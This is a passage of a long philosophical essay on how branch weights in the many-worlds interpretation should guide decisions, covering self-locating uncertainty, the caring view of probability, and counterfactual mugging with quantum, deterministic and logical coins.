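It is not obvious how credences that exist only after a split should guide Alice's decisions before it. Sebens and Carroll consider a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if her evenly weighted coin lands tails. While still ignorant of the result, each successor values the bet at 0.5 × $50 − $20 = $5 and wishes that Alice had accepted, so it seems reasonable for her to accept before the toss. On their account, she is deciding how to distribute money among her successors rather than gambling on an unknown result.

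After the successors look, the one who sees heads is $20 poorer and "may well not endorse the bet". Sebens and Carroll do not find this surprising, since even the most careful gamblers sometimes lose and then wish they had not bet.

Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that the argument does not explain why Alice should choose as her successors will later wish. The philosopher David Wallace has proposed axioms that would require something like this, but Sebens and Carroll think those axioms would classify some rational agents as irrational. They also acknowledge that the argument requires her successors to care only about their own branches. If her successors care about the average wealth of the whole group, the machine's extra coin toss makes the bet unfavorable, because two of the three then lose $20 while one gains $30, an average loss of about $3.33.

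### Asking Alice before and after she looks

Omega can ask Alice while she doesn't know which branch she is in only if it asks in both branches, because she could infer her branch from a request made only after tails. Suppose Omega asks each Alice, before she opens her eyes, whether she favours a policy of paying $100 if she turns out to be in the tails branch. Her credence in each branch is 0.5, so she values the policy at $4,950, as an updateless agent does.

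If she could set up an automatic payment at this point, she would. Suppose she cannot. When she opens her eyes and sees tails, her credence in being in the heads branch drops to zero. Paying is now worth −$100, so she refuses.

Her approval of the policy therefore doesn't help unless she can bind herself to it. A reliable Omega foresees that she will refuse to pay after looking, so the Alice in the heads branch gets no money. In Nesov's original puzzle, she hears of the game only after the coin toss, so she can't even approve the policy beforehand.

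On the updating view, the change is reasonable because Alice has learned something. Before she looked, she might have been the one who would receive $10,000, and now she knows she is not. Neither her values nor her opinion of the physics has changed. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* summarises a further reason from Carroll's popular book *Something Deeply Hidden*. Someone who loses a dollar on an even bet in this branch has little reason to be happy that she won a million in another, because after the split the two are different people and one's gain does not make up for the other's loss.

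The updating view depends on Carroll's reason, which concerns what Alice cares about. If the coin is quantum, the $10,000 in the heads branch is real money, and Alice can know which branch she is in and still want her other successor to have it. Her new belief leads her to refuse only if we also assume that each successor cares solely about her own branch. The comparison with the gambler does not supply that assumption, because a gambler who has lost can only regret the bet, while Alice can still decide to keep her $100.

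### Whether any single agent is uncertain

Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, denies that anyone is ever in the period of ignorance. To be uncertain which branch she is in, Alice has to be in one, and Gao takes this to require that her physical state record the result. She also has to be unaware of the result, and Gao argues that no system can meet both conditions. Alice would need a memory module, which holds the record but has no beliefs, and a decision module, which has beliefs but no record. The decision module is in the same state in both branches, so Gao holds that there is no fact about which one it is in. The two modules together can't meet both conditions either, because if information flows between them, Alice knows the result, and if it does not, they are not a single agent.

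A defender can reply that Alice's surroundings put her in a branch. Vaidman's sleeper is in room A or room B whatever her brain has recorded. Gao answers that the room merely records the result in place of the memory module. The sleeper and the room together contain the result, so together they cannot be ignorant of it. The sleeper alone is not in a particular branch, so there is no fact about her branch for her to be ignorant of.

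This answer is unconvincing. A woman with a sealed letter in her pocket does not know what is written in it, even though she and the letter together contain the information. Gao would reply that the letter has nothing to do with who she is, whereas the record of a result is what distinguishes one copy of an observer from another. The record may determine which branch an observer is in, but it does not follow that the observer knows which branch that is. The sleeper's two copies also differ physically, since they are lying in different places, yet neither knows which branch it is in.

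Gao's argument is stronger when the measurement has not yet affected Alice, not even by moving her. One can then describe the state as containing one Alice or two, and Sebens and Carroll admit that quantum theory does not determine the choice. Someone who prefers to say there is one Alice has good reason to doubt that she is already in either branch.

If Gao is right, Alice can no longer treat the $4,950 as an expected value based on not knowing which branch she is in. She can still refuse to pay after looking, because by then her brain has recorded tails, so even by Gao's standard she is in the tails branch and can know it.

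### Counting branches instead

In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja accepts the uncertainty for the sake of argument but disputes the credences. His rule, Indexed Branch-Counting, requires an agent to count the branches consistent with her evidence at the moment she looks. In the case of the machine that tosses another coin only after heads, if Alice looks at her own coin before the machine acts, there are two branches, so her credence in heads should be one half. If she keeps her eyes shut until the machine has finished, there are three branches, two of them with heads, so her credence should be two thirds. Fixing the moment of counting is meant to avoid the shift in credence that Sebens and Carroll found odd.

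Khawaja's main argument is that this rule makes Alice's successors as accurate as possible. Let each successor's error be the squared distance between her credence in heads and the truth, which is 1 in a heads branch and 0 in a tails branch. With two successors in heads branches, one in a tails branch, and a credence of x in heads, the total error is

2(1 − x)² + x²

This comes to 0.75 if x is one half and reaches its minimum, about 0.67, when x is two thirds. Weighting each successor's error by the weight of her branch would make one half the best answer again, but Khawaja sees no reason to do so, because pain in a low-weight branch hurts just as much as pain in any other.

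Sebens and Carroll would reply that a coin toss elsewhere is irrelevant to Alice's relation to her own coin. Khawaja asks why she should follow a principle that leaves her successors less accurate overall. Neither side can show that it is right without settling whether every successor counts equally, and the accuracy argument assumes that they do.

The usual Everettian reply is that branches are too loosely defined to have a definite number, since dividing the quantum state more finely or coarsely changes the number. Khawaja responds that a vague rule can still be a rule, so if the share of branches with heads lies somewhere in a range, Alice's credence can be a range too. That answers the charge of incoherence, but a wide range would give her little guidance.

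Saunders instead divides the state into branches of equal weight and counts those, and the count then agrees with the Born rule. He objects to ordinary branch counting because its results are discontinuous. As the amplitude for tails shrinks towards zero, tails keeps its full share of the branches, then loses them all when the amplitude reaches zero. Khawaja answers that Saunders's equal-weight branches are not the ones that decoherence produces, and that continuity matters for the laws of motion but not for a rule about credences.

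Khawaja presents the conflict with the Born rule as a problem for the Everett interpretation, and Sebens and Carroll agree that existing experiments would already have refuted it if branch counting were correct. In the mugging, counting changes the value of the policy but not the reversal. If an irrelevant measurement splits the tails branch in two before Alice looks, a policy of paying is worth about $3,267 instead of $4,950. With more than a hundred tails branches for every heads branch, she would reject the policy even before looking. Once she has seen tails, she refuses to pay however many branches there are.

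### Expecting to survive

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment about what an agent should expect when one of its branches contains no successor. A machine kills Alice instantly if a quantum coin lands tails. The physicist Euan Squires noted that someone in her position should apparently always expect to survive, because they have no successor in the tails branch to observe anything. Tegmark accepts the implications of this idea, while Carroll, Wallace and the philosopher David Papineau reject it.

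The sceptics can reply by appealing to the period of ignorance. If Alice lives for even a short time after the split, each branch contains a copy of her who can wonder whether she has already received a fatal dose of radiation. If the branches have equal weight, each copy should be only 50% confident that she will survive.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that there may be no such interval. Its example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path, so nobody could see it coming. If branching spreads no faster than light, the split reaches Alice at the same moment as the bubble that kills her.

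Sebens and Carroll's argument about measurements without a delay can be adapted to this case. If there is any delay, however brief, Alice should give survival a credence of one half. It would be very odd if shortening the delay from a billionth of a second to nothing made her certain to survive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that "What should I expect?" can mean two things. If Alice is asking what will happen, both branches matter and the Born rule applies. If she is asking what her successors will experience, only branches with successors matter. Papineau calls the step to certain survival "premature renormalisation", because it gives Alice beforehand the confidence that a survivor is entitled to afterwards.

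The argument from short delays is a good reason not to call survival certain, but it does not settle whether Alice should use the machine. Even if she knows the weight of each branch and who is alive in it, she still has to decide how much a branch without her should count. Wallace concedes that he has no decisive argument against people who would ignore such branches when only their own experiences are at stake. Carroll would count them, because many people dread ceasing to exist and the branch where Alice dies is as much a part of her future as the one where she lives.

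## The caring view, on which branch weights measure concern

Alice's choice about the lethal machine depends on how much a branch without her should count. On the caring view, every choice that involves branch weights likewise depends on how much each branch should count. The weights measure how much an agent cares about each branch, so the agent can use them without being uncertain about anything.

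### Caring about every successor

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that Alice, about to toss a quantum coin, should feel that she knows exactly what will happen, even to her. Like Sebens and Carroll, Greaves thinks Alice has nothing to be uncertain about before the toss, because there is no further fact about which successor will be Alice. Alice may still be briefly ignorant after the split, but Greaves does not need that ignorance to explain the weights.

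Decision theory usually deals with uncertainty, as when someone must decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. Leonard Savage proved that if her preferences meet certain conditions, she chooses as if she had assigned a probability to each state of the weather and were maximising expected utility. The physicist David Deutsch replaced the states of the weather with the branches that a measurement will produce, so that the theory can apply even to someone who is certain of everything relevant. Savage's theorem then attaches numbers to branches, and Greaves interprets these numbers as degrees of care. She argues that the reasons a person with one future has for caring about it are equally reasons for Alice to care about all of hers.

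Suppose a bookmaker offers Alice a ticket that pays $1 if the 0.9/0.1 coin lands heads. If she buys it for 90 cents, her heads successor ends up 10 cents ahead and her tails successor 90 cents behind. If she is indifferent between buying and not buying at that price, the usual explanation is that she thinks heads is 90 per cent likely. Greaves would say instead that a cent in the heads branch matters to Alice nine times as much as a cent in the tails branch, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

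The caring view solves the incoherence problem, because Alice can care to some degree about an outcome that is certain to occur. It does not explain why the degree should be 0.9. Greaves thinks an Everettian needs a principle of rationality that requires her to care about her future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. Without this principle, the Everettian would have no guide to action and, on a plausible account of evidence, no reason to believe quantum theory.

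Deutsch and Wallace tried to prove the principle from axioms of rational preference. Greaves thinks that giving up uncertainty undermines one of these axioms, Measurement Neutrality, which requires Alice to be indifferent to how a laboratory carries out a given measurement if the prizes stay the same. The procedure seems irrelevant if she is betting on an unknown result. But different procedures can produce different patterns of branches, and if she is deciding which branches to bring about, she would need a reason not to care about that. Greaves concludes that Everettians should accept the Born rule as "something of a primitive", without deriving it from anything more basic.

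Her principle covers only an agent's future branches, so it doesn't settle whether to pay in the mugging. Before an evenly weighted toss, Alice has both branches in her future and values the policy of paying at $4,950. Once she has seen tails, the heads branch is no longer in her future. Whether she pays then depends on how much she cares about a branch that has split off from her own.

### Dai's two universes

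Years before he proposed updateless decision theory, Dai had asked why concern should follow any measure at all. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, a message to a mailing list about theories on which all possible universes exist, described two deterministic universes. Universe A has measure 0.9 and universe B has measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, someone offers the agent a $10 bet on "a" at even odds. The standard calculation favours taking it:

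0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8

An agent that cared only about universe B would reject the bet, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that. The measures affect the choice only if they enter the agent's utility function, and he could not see why they had to.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that measure links the theory to experience. He argued that people are more likely to find themselves living through events of high measure, so they cannot treat it as a label to use as they like. He compared Dai's agent to a gambler in a single universe who cares only about what happens if an event with a 10 per cent chance occurs. Such a gambler might be rational in a sense but would fare badly.

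Dai thought the comparison failed. In a single universe, evolution would soon eliminate the gambler. But if both universes exist, the agent that cares only about B does very well in B, while people who follow the measure do well in A and badly in B, so each side succeeds in the universe it cares about. Finney answered that people are more likely to encounter high-measure worlds, and suggested picturing the measure as a number of copies, as if someone ran nine simulations of A for every one of B. Dai pointed out that the people inside would notice no difference, and asked why they should care nine times as much about A. He also did not accept that people should ignore what they will never observe, noting that they write wills and set up foundations.

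Finney's objection is stronger here than it would be against Greaves. The two universes are separate from the start, so an agent in one of them can wonder which it is in and think A more likely. On Greaves's account, Alice has no such question to ask before a quantum toss. However, amplitudes have physical effects through interference that do not depend on anyone's preferences, whereas the measure of a whole universe may have none. An Everettian can therefore tie her concern to a physical quantity, even if she still needs a reason to do so.

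Dai ended the exchange by proposing that all possible universes exist and that no objective measure applies to them. Each agent's measure would then be a subjective choice about how much to care about each universe.

### Four readings of probability

After proposing updateless decision theory, Dai returned to the subject in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* He listed four interpretations of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds and the difficulties he saw in each.

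| What exists | What the weights mean | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Beliefs about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and lucky that it contains life. Nobody knows what process selected it. |
| All possible worlds | Beliefs about which world one is in | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights can't all be equal. |
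| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and nobody knows what process decides. |
| All possible worlds | How much one cares about each world | The choice still seems arbitrary, and working out one's values is already hard. |

Arbitrariness is a problem for all four interpretations. An agent's starting weights should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. Dai's example is a prior that treats the history of the world as the output of a universal computer running a random program. Defining this prior requires choosing a particular universal computer, and nothing justifies choosing one over another. Dai thinks appealing to evolution only moves the problem back, because if evolution gave people sensible starting weights by a process like updating, that process needed starting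 weights too.

Dai leaned towards the caring interpretation because people may have arbitrary values, whereas an arbitrary belief about which world is real looks like a mistake. His argument is less compelling for quantum branches, since the physics already supplies a natural set of weights.

### Updating as a change of concern

An expected-utility calculation multiplies the value of what happens in a branch by the branch's weight, and only the product affects the choice. After seeing tails, an updating agent multiplies Omega's $10,000 by zero. The zero could represent either the belief that the agent is not in the heads branch or indifference to that branch. One can therefore describe updating as a change in what an agent cares about. On this description, the agent that sees tails rules nothing out but stops caring about branches where nobody has its present experiences.

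Belief in a location seems to be all or nothing once the agent has looked, but concern can come in degrees. Suppose the branches have equal weight, and let λ be how much the agent in the tails branch values a dollar in the heads branch, compared with a dollar in its own. If Omega asks for a cost C after tails and would give a prize D after heads, then

Value of paying = λ × D − C

The agent should pay if λ is greater than C/D. In Nesov's game, this threshold is $100/$10,000, or 0.01. If the prize is only $101, the threshold rises to $100/$101, or about 0.99. The table gives the value of paying, measured in dollars of the agent's own branch.

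| Concern for the heads branch (λ) | Prize $10,000, cost $100 | Prize $101, cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$100, so refuse | −$100, so refuse |
| 0.5 | $4,900, so pay | −$49.50, so refuse |
| 1 | $1 × 9,900 = $9,900, so pay | $1, so pay |

An agent with λ = 0 chooses like an updating agent that doesn't care about other branches, and an agent with λ = 1 chooses like an updateless agent. An agent with λ = 0.5 is only partly updateless but still pays in Nesov's game, so paying there is poor evidence that an agent is fully updateless.

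Caring less about other branches does little to stop an agent from destroying her own world in the harsher game, where tails has a weight of only 0.001 and Omega rewards a willingness to destroy it. If λ is how much she cares about other branches relative to her own, and each branch is multiplied by its weight, she should choose destruction when λ × 0.999 is greater than 0.001. She would still destroy her world if λ were only 0.01.

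The discount might also depend on what is at stake. Alice could want hungry people to eat in every branch, but care about her own comfort only in her current branch. Her λ would then be close to 1 if Omega's prize went to famine relief and close to 0 if it paid for the other Alice's holiday. Her preferences about others would be updateless, while her preferences about herself would change with what she observes.

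Alice can be certain that she is in the tails branch at any of these values of λ. On the caring view, as on the updateless view, it therefore doesn't follow from "I am in the tails branch" that "only the tails branch should count". The caring view doesn't require her to pay, however, because the value of λ depends on her preferences.

### Why squared amplitude?

Papineau, who rejected the step from quantum suicide to certain survival, thinks that Everettians do not have to justify caring in proportion to squared amplitude. Huw Price sets out Papineau's argument in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008). People who believe in a single world governed by chance also weight outcomes by their probabilities, but they want good results, and choosing by the probabilities does not guarantee them. Papineau finds no accepted explanation of why they should choose this way. He concludes that Everettians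 can stipulate that squared amplitudes play the same role, with as much justification as anyone else has, which is "no good justification at all".

Price thinks this exaggerates the difficulty in the single-world case. In his view, a probability simply is a guide to decisions under uncertainty, as a map of water sources is a guide to where to drink. Someone who has adopted the map doesn't need a further reason to follow it. If there is only one world, a person can give little weight to an improbable injury because she is confident that nobody will suffer it. But if the injury occurs in a low-weight branch, somebody is certain to suffer it, and Price calls this "real pain, despite its weight".

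His example begins with a shark biting off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to replace it with a copy of his left leg. He is happy to accept a small risk of ending up with no legs. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's good leg, and leave the copy legless in another ward. He is now much less willing to go ahead. Learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight does not make him feel better.

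Price still prefers Greaves's view to the idea that Alice is uncertain which successor she will be. He notes that decision theory has never required people to experience the results of their choices, since someone on her deathbed can prefer one future to another. But if Alice can care about anyone in any branch, she may also care how the branches compare, perhaps because she wants to avoid gross unfairness between them. In that case, she need not maximise a weighted sum.

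Greaves suggests that successors in low-weight branches are completely real but there is "less of them". Price replies that he cannot see why his concern for someone should depend on how much of that person exists.

Price is right that decision theory alone does not require concern to follow squared amplitude, but ignoring weight altogether would be unworkable. He observes that whatever an Everettian decides, some successors will fail to do it. If almost every act leads to almost every outcome in some branch, and all those outcomes count equally, Alice has no reason to prefer one act to another. She needs to count low-weight branches for less, and squared amplitude is the obvious candidate for the weighting. This gives her a practical reason to use the weights, but it does not explain why a low-weight successor's pain should matter less.

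In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), Jacques Mallah tries to supply the explanation. He agrees with Greaves that the weights in decisions about future branches come from preferences, not uncertainty, but proposes that they measure the amount of consciousness in each branch, so that a heavier branch in effect contains more people. Alice can then care equally about everyone and still favour the heavier branch, because more people benefit there. This is compatible with Vaidman's remark that life in a low-weight branch is just as vivid, since Mallah's proposal concerns the number of lives, not their vividness.

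It also gives Alice a reason to avoid the lethal machine. Everyone who survives an evenly weighted toss remembers heads, but the machine has halved the amount of Alice's conscious life. Mallah compares this loss to reducing the number of people, and says that neglecting it leads to the "quantum immortality" fallacy. He applies the same reasoning to Bob, who can either inherit $1 million or split into two identical copies with $500,000 each. Mallah thinks it rational to choose the split because it doubles the amount of conscious life.

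Nobody has shown that the amount of consciousness in a branch is proportional to its squared amplitude. Mallah wants to find out by counting how many times a physical system runs the computation that makes up a given mind. If there are two identical computer brains and one different one, this count gives a two-thirds probability of being one of the identical pair. He admits it is unclear how to count the computations in a quantum state. Assuming that minds are computations, he would consider the usual Everett interpretation refuted if the correct count conflicted with the Born rule.

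The philosopher David Albert parodied unsupported claims that there is more of someone in a branch by proposing to multiply squared amplitude by the agent's body mass, because there is more of the agent in the branches where he is fatter. Mallah's explanation will remain incomplete until someone can say why consciousness varies with squared amplitude and not with a quantity like Albert's.

### A physical law or a taste

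If the weights are preferences, it seems that people could choose whatever weights suit them. A commenter under Dai's list of interpretations asked why, on the caring reading, people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything turns out well. On that reading, a creationist and a rational atheist would differ only in taste.

Dai replied that thinking something does not make it so. He argued that the right decision still depends in a lawful way on what a person cares about, and that people do not generally care only about the worlds where they get their way. He asked whether the commenter, after hearing a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would spend everything on lottery tickets. If not, he said, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter found this a good point, but recalled trying wishful thinking and experiencing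 only failure.

That experience is the commenter's best argument, because the Born rule looks like something physicists discovered in the laboratory, and people don't learn what they care about by counting detector clicks. A defender of the caring view can answer that an agent does learn what it cares about from observed frequencies, at least in the sense of learning which of its concerns its choices can serve.

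Suppose half of Alice's concern follows squared amplitude and the other half treats every sequence of results equally. She tosses the 0.9/0.1 coin ten times and sees nine heads followed by a tail. Her branch gets about 3.9 per cent of the first half's weight but, as one of 1,024 sequences, only about 0.1 per cent of the second's. The first half therefore counts about forty times as much as the second in her decisions there. If she keeps the same two kinds of concern for the next toss, she should bet as though heads had a probability of about 0.89, close to the Born rule's 0.9.

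The calculation works only because some of Alice's concern followed squared amplitude to begin with. Someone who cared equally about all sequences would see the same ten results and still be willing to bet on tails at even odds. On the caring view, this person has made no error about the coin and is merely in a branch that contains very little of what she cares about. Many people will find that hard to believe when she keeps losing money in the branches that carry most of the weight. Alice can use the frequencies to judge which of her concerns she is well placed to act on, but not to decide what to care about.

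### Caring weights without probabilities

In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi argues that no definition of probability works for every question. One definition starts from a prior that favours hypotheses a short computer program can generate. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language, a short program can generate "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room".

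Defining probabilities by bets also causes trouble. Suppose Alice again wakes once or twice depending on a fair coin, and forgets each waking. Whenever she wakes, she may choose a chocolate that she gets only if the coin gave the single waking, or a chocolate that she gets with probability p. If eating two chocolates and forgetting them is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when

1/2 = p/2 + 2p/2

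so p is one third. If an exact repeat of a forgotten experience adds nothing, what matters after two wakings is the chance of getting at least one chocolate, 2p − p². She is then indifferent when

1/2 = p/2 + (2p − p²)/2

and p is about 0.38. Her supposed probability of the single waking has changed because of what she values, although nothing about the coin has changed.

Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday matters such as rain. For stranger questions, he asks which act leads to a better world by his values. Taking an umbrella helps the versions of him in rainy worlds and inconveniences the versions in dry ones, so he needs a way to weigh one group against the other. One reader objected that flaws in particular definitions of probability do not discredit the concept in general, and that being likely is different from winning hypothetical bets. The objection seems fair, because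 the chocolate example shows that bets can measure values as well as beliefs but does not prove that there are no beliefs to measure.

In the last post of the series, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi proposes dividing his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and moments, and capping the value he can get from each. He gives about 0.1 per cent of his concern to the weighting Scott Garrabrant had suggested, which is to care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to other features, such as how dramatic or how good a world is.

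Someone who cares mostly about dramatic worlds might be expected to act very strangely. Matolcsi argues that observation prevents this. All objects fall with the same acceleration and no dragons defy gravity, so he seems to be in a simple world, where he can do little for the most dramatic ones. He could still affect them if, for instance, a deity in a dramatic world were recruiting helpers from simple ones. He gives such stories 0.1 per cent, because he sees no reason to favour simplicity more as a means to drama than as an end in itself, and then divides by four because they are contrived. His influence comes to

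Simple worlds: 0.1%

All other worlds: 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%

The other worlds therefore account for about a fifth of his influence. He lowers this to about 1 per cent because he thinks he lives at an unusually important time for the simple worlds and has little idea how to help the others. In a comment under *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says that even a broad set of starting weights leads back to a largely materialist outlook.

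Matolcsi admits the numbers are "kind of made up", and the result is sensitive to them. If he gave the contrived stories 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the other worlds would account for about 71 per cent of his influence at the first step instead of 20 per cent. His argument also concerns worlds with different laws, whereas Everett branches share laws and differ in their results. Seeing that everything falls at the same rate would give Alice no reason to prefer weighting sequences by squared amplitude to counting them equally.

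## Whether the other branch has to be real

Alice's other successor exists, but after a deterministic coin lands tails there is no such person, so an agent that pays Omega gives up $100 to benefit nobody. Nesov raises this case in a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*. He stipulates that the coin lands the same way in an overwhelming majority of branches, measured by weight, and that the agent does not care about the rest, so Omega only asks for money in the branches the agent cares about.

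The postscript rules out the easy answer that somebody in another branch receives the $10,000. Tails must have nearly all the branch weight, because an agent that counts every real branch would still pay if heads had more than about 1 per cent.

Drescher defended a similar sacrifice before Nesov wrote his post. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a small box containing $1,000. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, discusses a version with two simulations of the agent and argues that the agent should give up the $1,000 even if the large box turns out to be empty. A review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*, attributes to him the broader claim that it can be rational to act for the sake of something one knows is already the case. That describes an agent that leaves the $1,000 when the large box is full. It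 is harder to accept that an agent should make the sacrifice when the box is empty, or when Omega makes its request after tails, because the agent then knows that what it is acting for is not the case.

Drescher thinks the real distribution of amplitude behind a quantum coin just makes it easier to justify paying, but someone else might think it is the only good reason to pay.

### Three coins compared

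Suppose the agent has seen tails, and Omega has correctly predicted that an agent like this one pays. The table compares an evenly weighted quantum coin with the other two coins, assuming that Everett was right and that the deterministic coin lands tails in every branch that matters.

| | Quantum coin | Deterministic coin | Logical coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the $10,000? | The successor in the heads branch | Nobody | Nobody |
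| Does the winner exist? | Yes | No, but heads was a consistent possibility | No, and heads would contradict arithmetic |
| Updateless view | Pay | Pay | Pay, if the weights on mathematical facts also stay fixed |
| Updating view | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pay only if the winner is real | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The updating agent refuses after a quantum coin only if it cares solely about its own branch. The rule in the last row is a version of the caring view that gives real branches their usual weights and no weight to worlds that do not exist.

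This rule can cost a real agent money. Suppose the deterministic coin had landed heads. Omega would have predicted that after tails the agent would dismiss the heads world as unreal and refuse to pay. The agent in the heads world would then get nothing, even though its world was the real one. Someone who follows the rule can reply that the coin landed tails in Nesov's story, so the agent who gets nothing doesn't exist. That is correct, but before the toss the agent would not have known how the coin would land.

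### An agent unsure which coin Omega used

An agent that has seen tails may not know whether Omega's coin was quantum. Let q be its credence that it was, and suppose the agent counts only real branches. If the coin was quantum, the two branches have a weight of one half each, and paying is worth $4,950. If it was deterministic, the tails world is all there is. Giving that world a weight of 1, the agent calculates

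Value of paying = q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $100

This is positive when q is greater than 100/5,050, or about 0.02. The agent could instead let the deterministic tails world keep the weight of one half that it had before the toss. Paying then costs only $50 in that world's contribution to the sum:

Value of paying = q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $50

Now q only has to be greater than 50/5,000, or 0.01.

The two thresholds differ because of what happens to the weight of the deterministic heads world. Suppose that, before the toss, the agent assigns credence 0.01 to a quantum coin, 0.495 to a deterministic coin that will land heads, and 0.495 to a deterministic coin that will land tails. After seeing tails, it drops the heads world, which leaves 0.01 and 0.495. If it does not rescale these numbers, it is using the second formula and is exactly at that formula's threshold. If it rescales them to sum to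 one, its credence in a quantum coin rises to 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and it is exactly at the first formula's threshold. The two thresholds can therefore describe the same agent, with q measured after the observation in the first formula and before it in the second.

They differ for an agent that treats seeing tails as learning its location. Such an agent expects to see tails with probability one half whether the coin is quantum or deterministic, so seeing tails gives it no evidence about which kind Omega used. Its credence that the coin is quantum stays at 0.01, and by the first formula it refuses. This seems the better way to update. An agent that only ruled out the deterministic heads world would become more confident after tails that the coin was quantum. By the same reasoning, it would also become more confident after heads, so it could predict its change of mind before looking.

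Both thresholds are very low. Someone certain that Omega used a quantum coin may still doubt Everett's interpretation, and q is then roughly their credence in it. A person who gave it a 5 per cent chance would still pay. A smaller prize raises the thresholds, which are 2C/(C + D) and C/D for a cost C and a prize D. With a prize of $101, they are about 0.995 and 0.990, so the agent must be nearly certain that the winner is real before paying.

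### A coin made of arithmetic

Nesov used a logical coin in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009). Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit. Nesov wanted to counter the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a digit could not have been different.

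He does this by moving to the next digit, which is 5. Omega now has to decide whether to give real money to a real agent, and the case where it asks for $100 contradicts arithmetic. Suppose the agent's policy is to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If Omega ran the agent's program unchanged, the program would calculate 5 and pay. The agent would then collect $10,000 under a policy that never pays when Omega asks. To prevent this, Omega replaces each check of whether the digit is odd with the answer "false" before running the program. The edited program does not pay the $100, so Omega gives the agent nothing.

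A commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega's reason for asking was that 0 is even. The commenter argued that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, because it would depend on how Omega chose to edit the code, and an agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite itself to suit. But one can objectively determine what a program would do if *told* that the digit was even, by running it with that input. Nesov replied that a mind's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one identifiable procedure, so Omega can replace that procedure without disturbing much else. Changing whether 1 is even would affect far more, but he expected the same idea to apply.

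The commenter also offered a justification for paying that doesn't suppose arithmetic could have been different. If the agent checks the digit and gets an even result, the digit may be even, or Omega may have altered the check. The agent cannot tell which, so it should act as though it does not know the digit.

Omega's prediction is harder to describe if the agent verifies the digit for itself, because a sound check cannot show an odd digit to be even. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so one can prove both that the agent would pay and that it would refuse by assuming that an odd digit is even. Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, considered letting Omega believe whichever conclusion had the much shorter proof. One asked why an agent should lose money merely because the digit happened to have a short proof of its own.

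Nesov's other suggestion avoids these problems by treating the choice of digit as the random event. Suppose Omega uses an evenly weighted quantum measurement to choose between the 10,000th and 10,001st digits of pi. In one branch the digit is 8 and Omega asks for $100, while in the other it is 5 and Omega may pay $10,000. Both situations are real, and pi has its usual digits in each, so an agent that pays only if the winner is real will pay. A logical coin is a distinct problem only if Omega was always going to use the same digit.

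### Whether to forget a calculation

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* contains an argument for paying in that case as well. An AI has to write a program that will face the logical mugging, and the AI will receive the proceeds. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay. Having it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is worth $4,950 to an AI that thinks the two equally likely.

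If the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi, it should write a program that pays. The program must pay even if it later becomes as obvious to it that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4. An AI that always acted as it would have programmed a successor to act would therefore need a fixed logical prior, which is a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that the AI keeps even after it has refuted some of them. The post's author found this conclusion startling because it seems to require making bargains that benefit copies of oneself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

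The argument depends on when the AI makes its choice. If the AI could work out the fact while writing the program, it would have no reason to accept the bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the intuition that an agent too weak to calculate the result should agree to pay. For a coin toss, the natural moment from which to judge a policy is just before the coin lands, but for a digit of pi the corresponding moment depends on how fast the agent can calculate, and comes sooner for a faster agent.

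A reader commenting on the 2012 post offered a reason for an updateless agent to treat arithmetic differently. An ordinary observation only locates the agent within a fixed collection of possible worlds, so the agent can choose a policy for the whole collection without updating. But a mathematical discovery may show that some of the worlds the agent had counted were never possible. The reader thought this broke the assumptions of updateless decision theory, and leaned towards not paying.

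On this account, an updateless agent can pay when the coin is quantum or deterministic but refuse when it is logical. Seeing tails does not change which branches exist or which worlds are possible, whereas calculating the digit corrects a mistake about what is possible. This distinction is sensible, but it does not defeat the argument about the successor program, because an AI that expected to refuse would still pay something in advance to be replaced by a program that would pay.

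### Paying when nobody benefits

The philosopher William MacAskill has defended a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires that an agent choose the option that yields the most when it is certain what each option will yield. After a deterministic or logical coin has landed tails, refusing yields $0 and paying yields −$100, so an agent that pays seems to violate the principle. If the coin is quantum, an agent that cares equally about both branches can pay without violating it, because both branches are part of the outcome and paying yields the most by the agent's own values.

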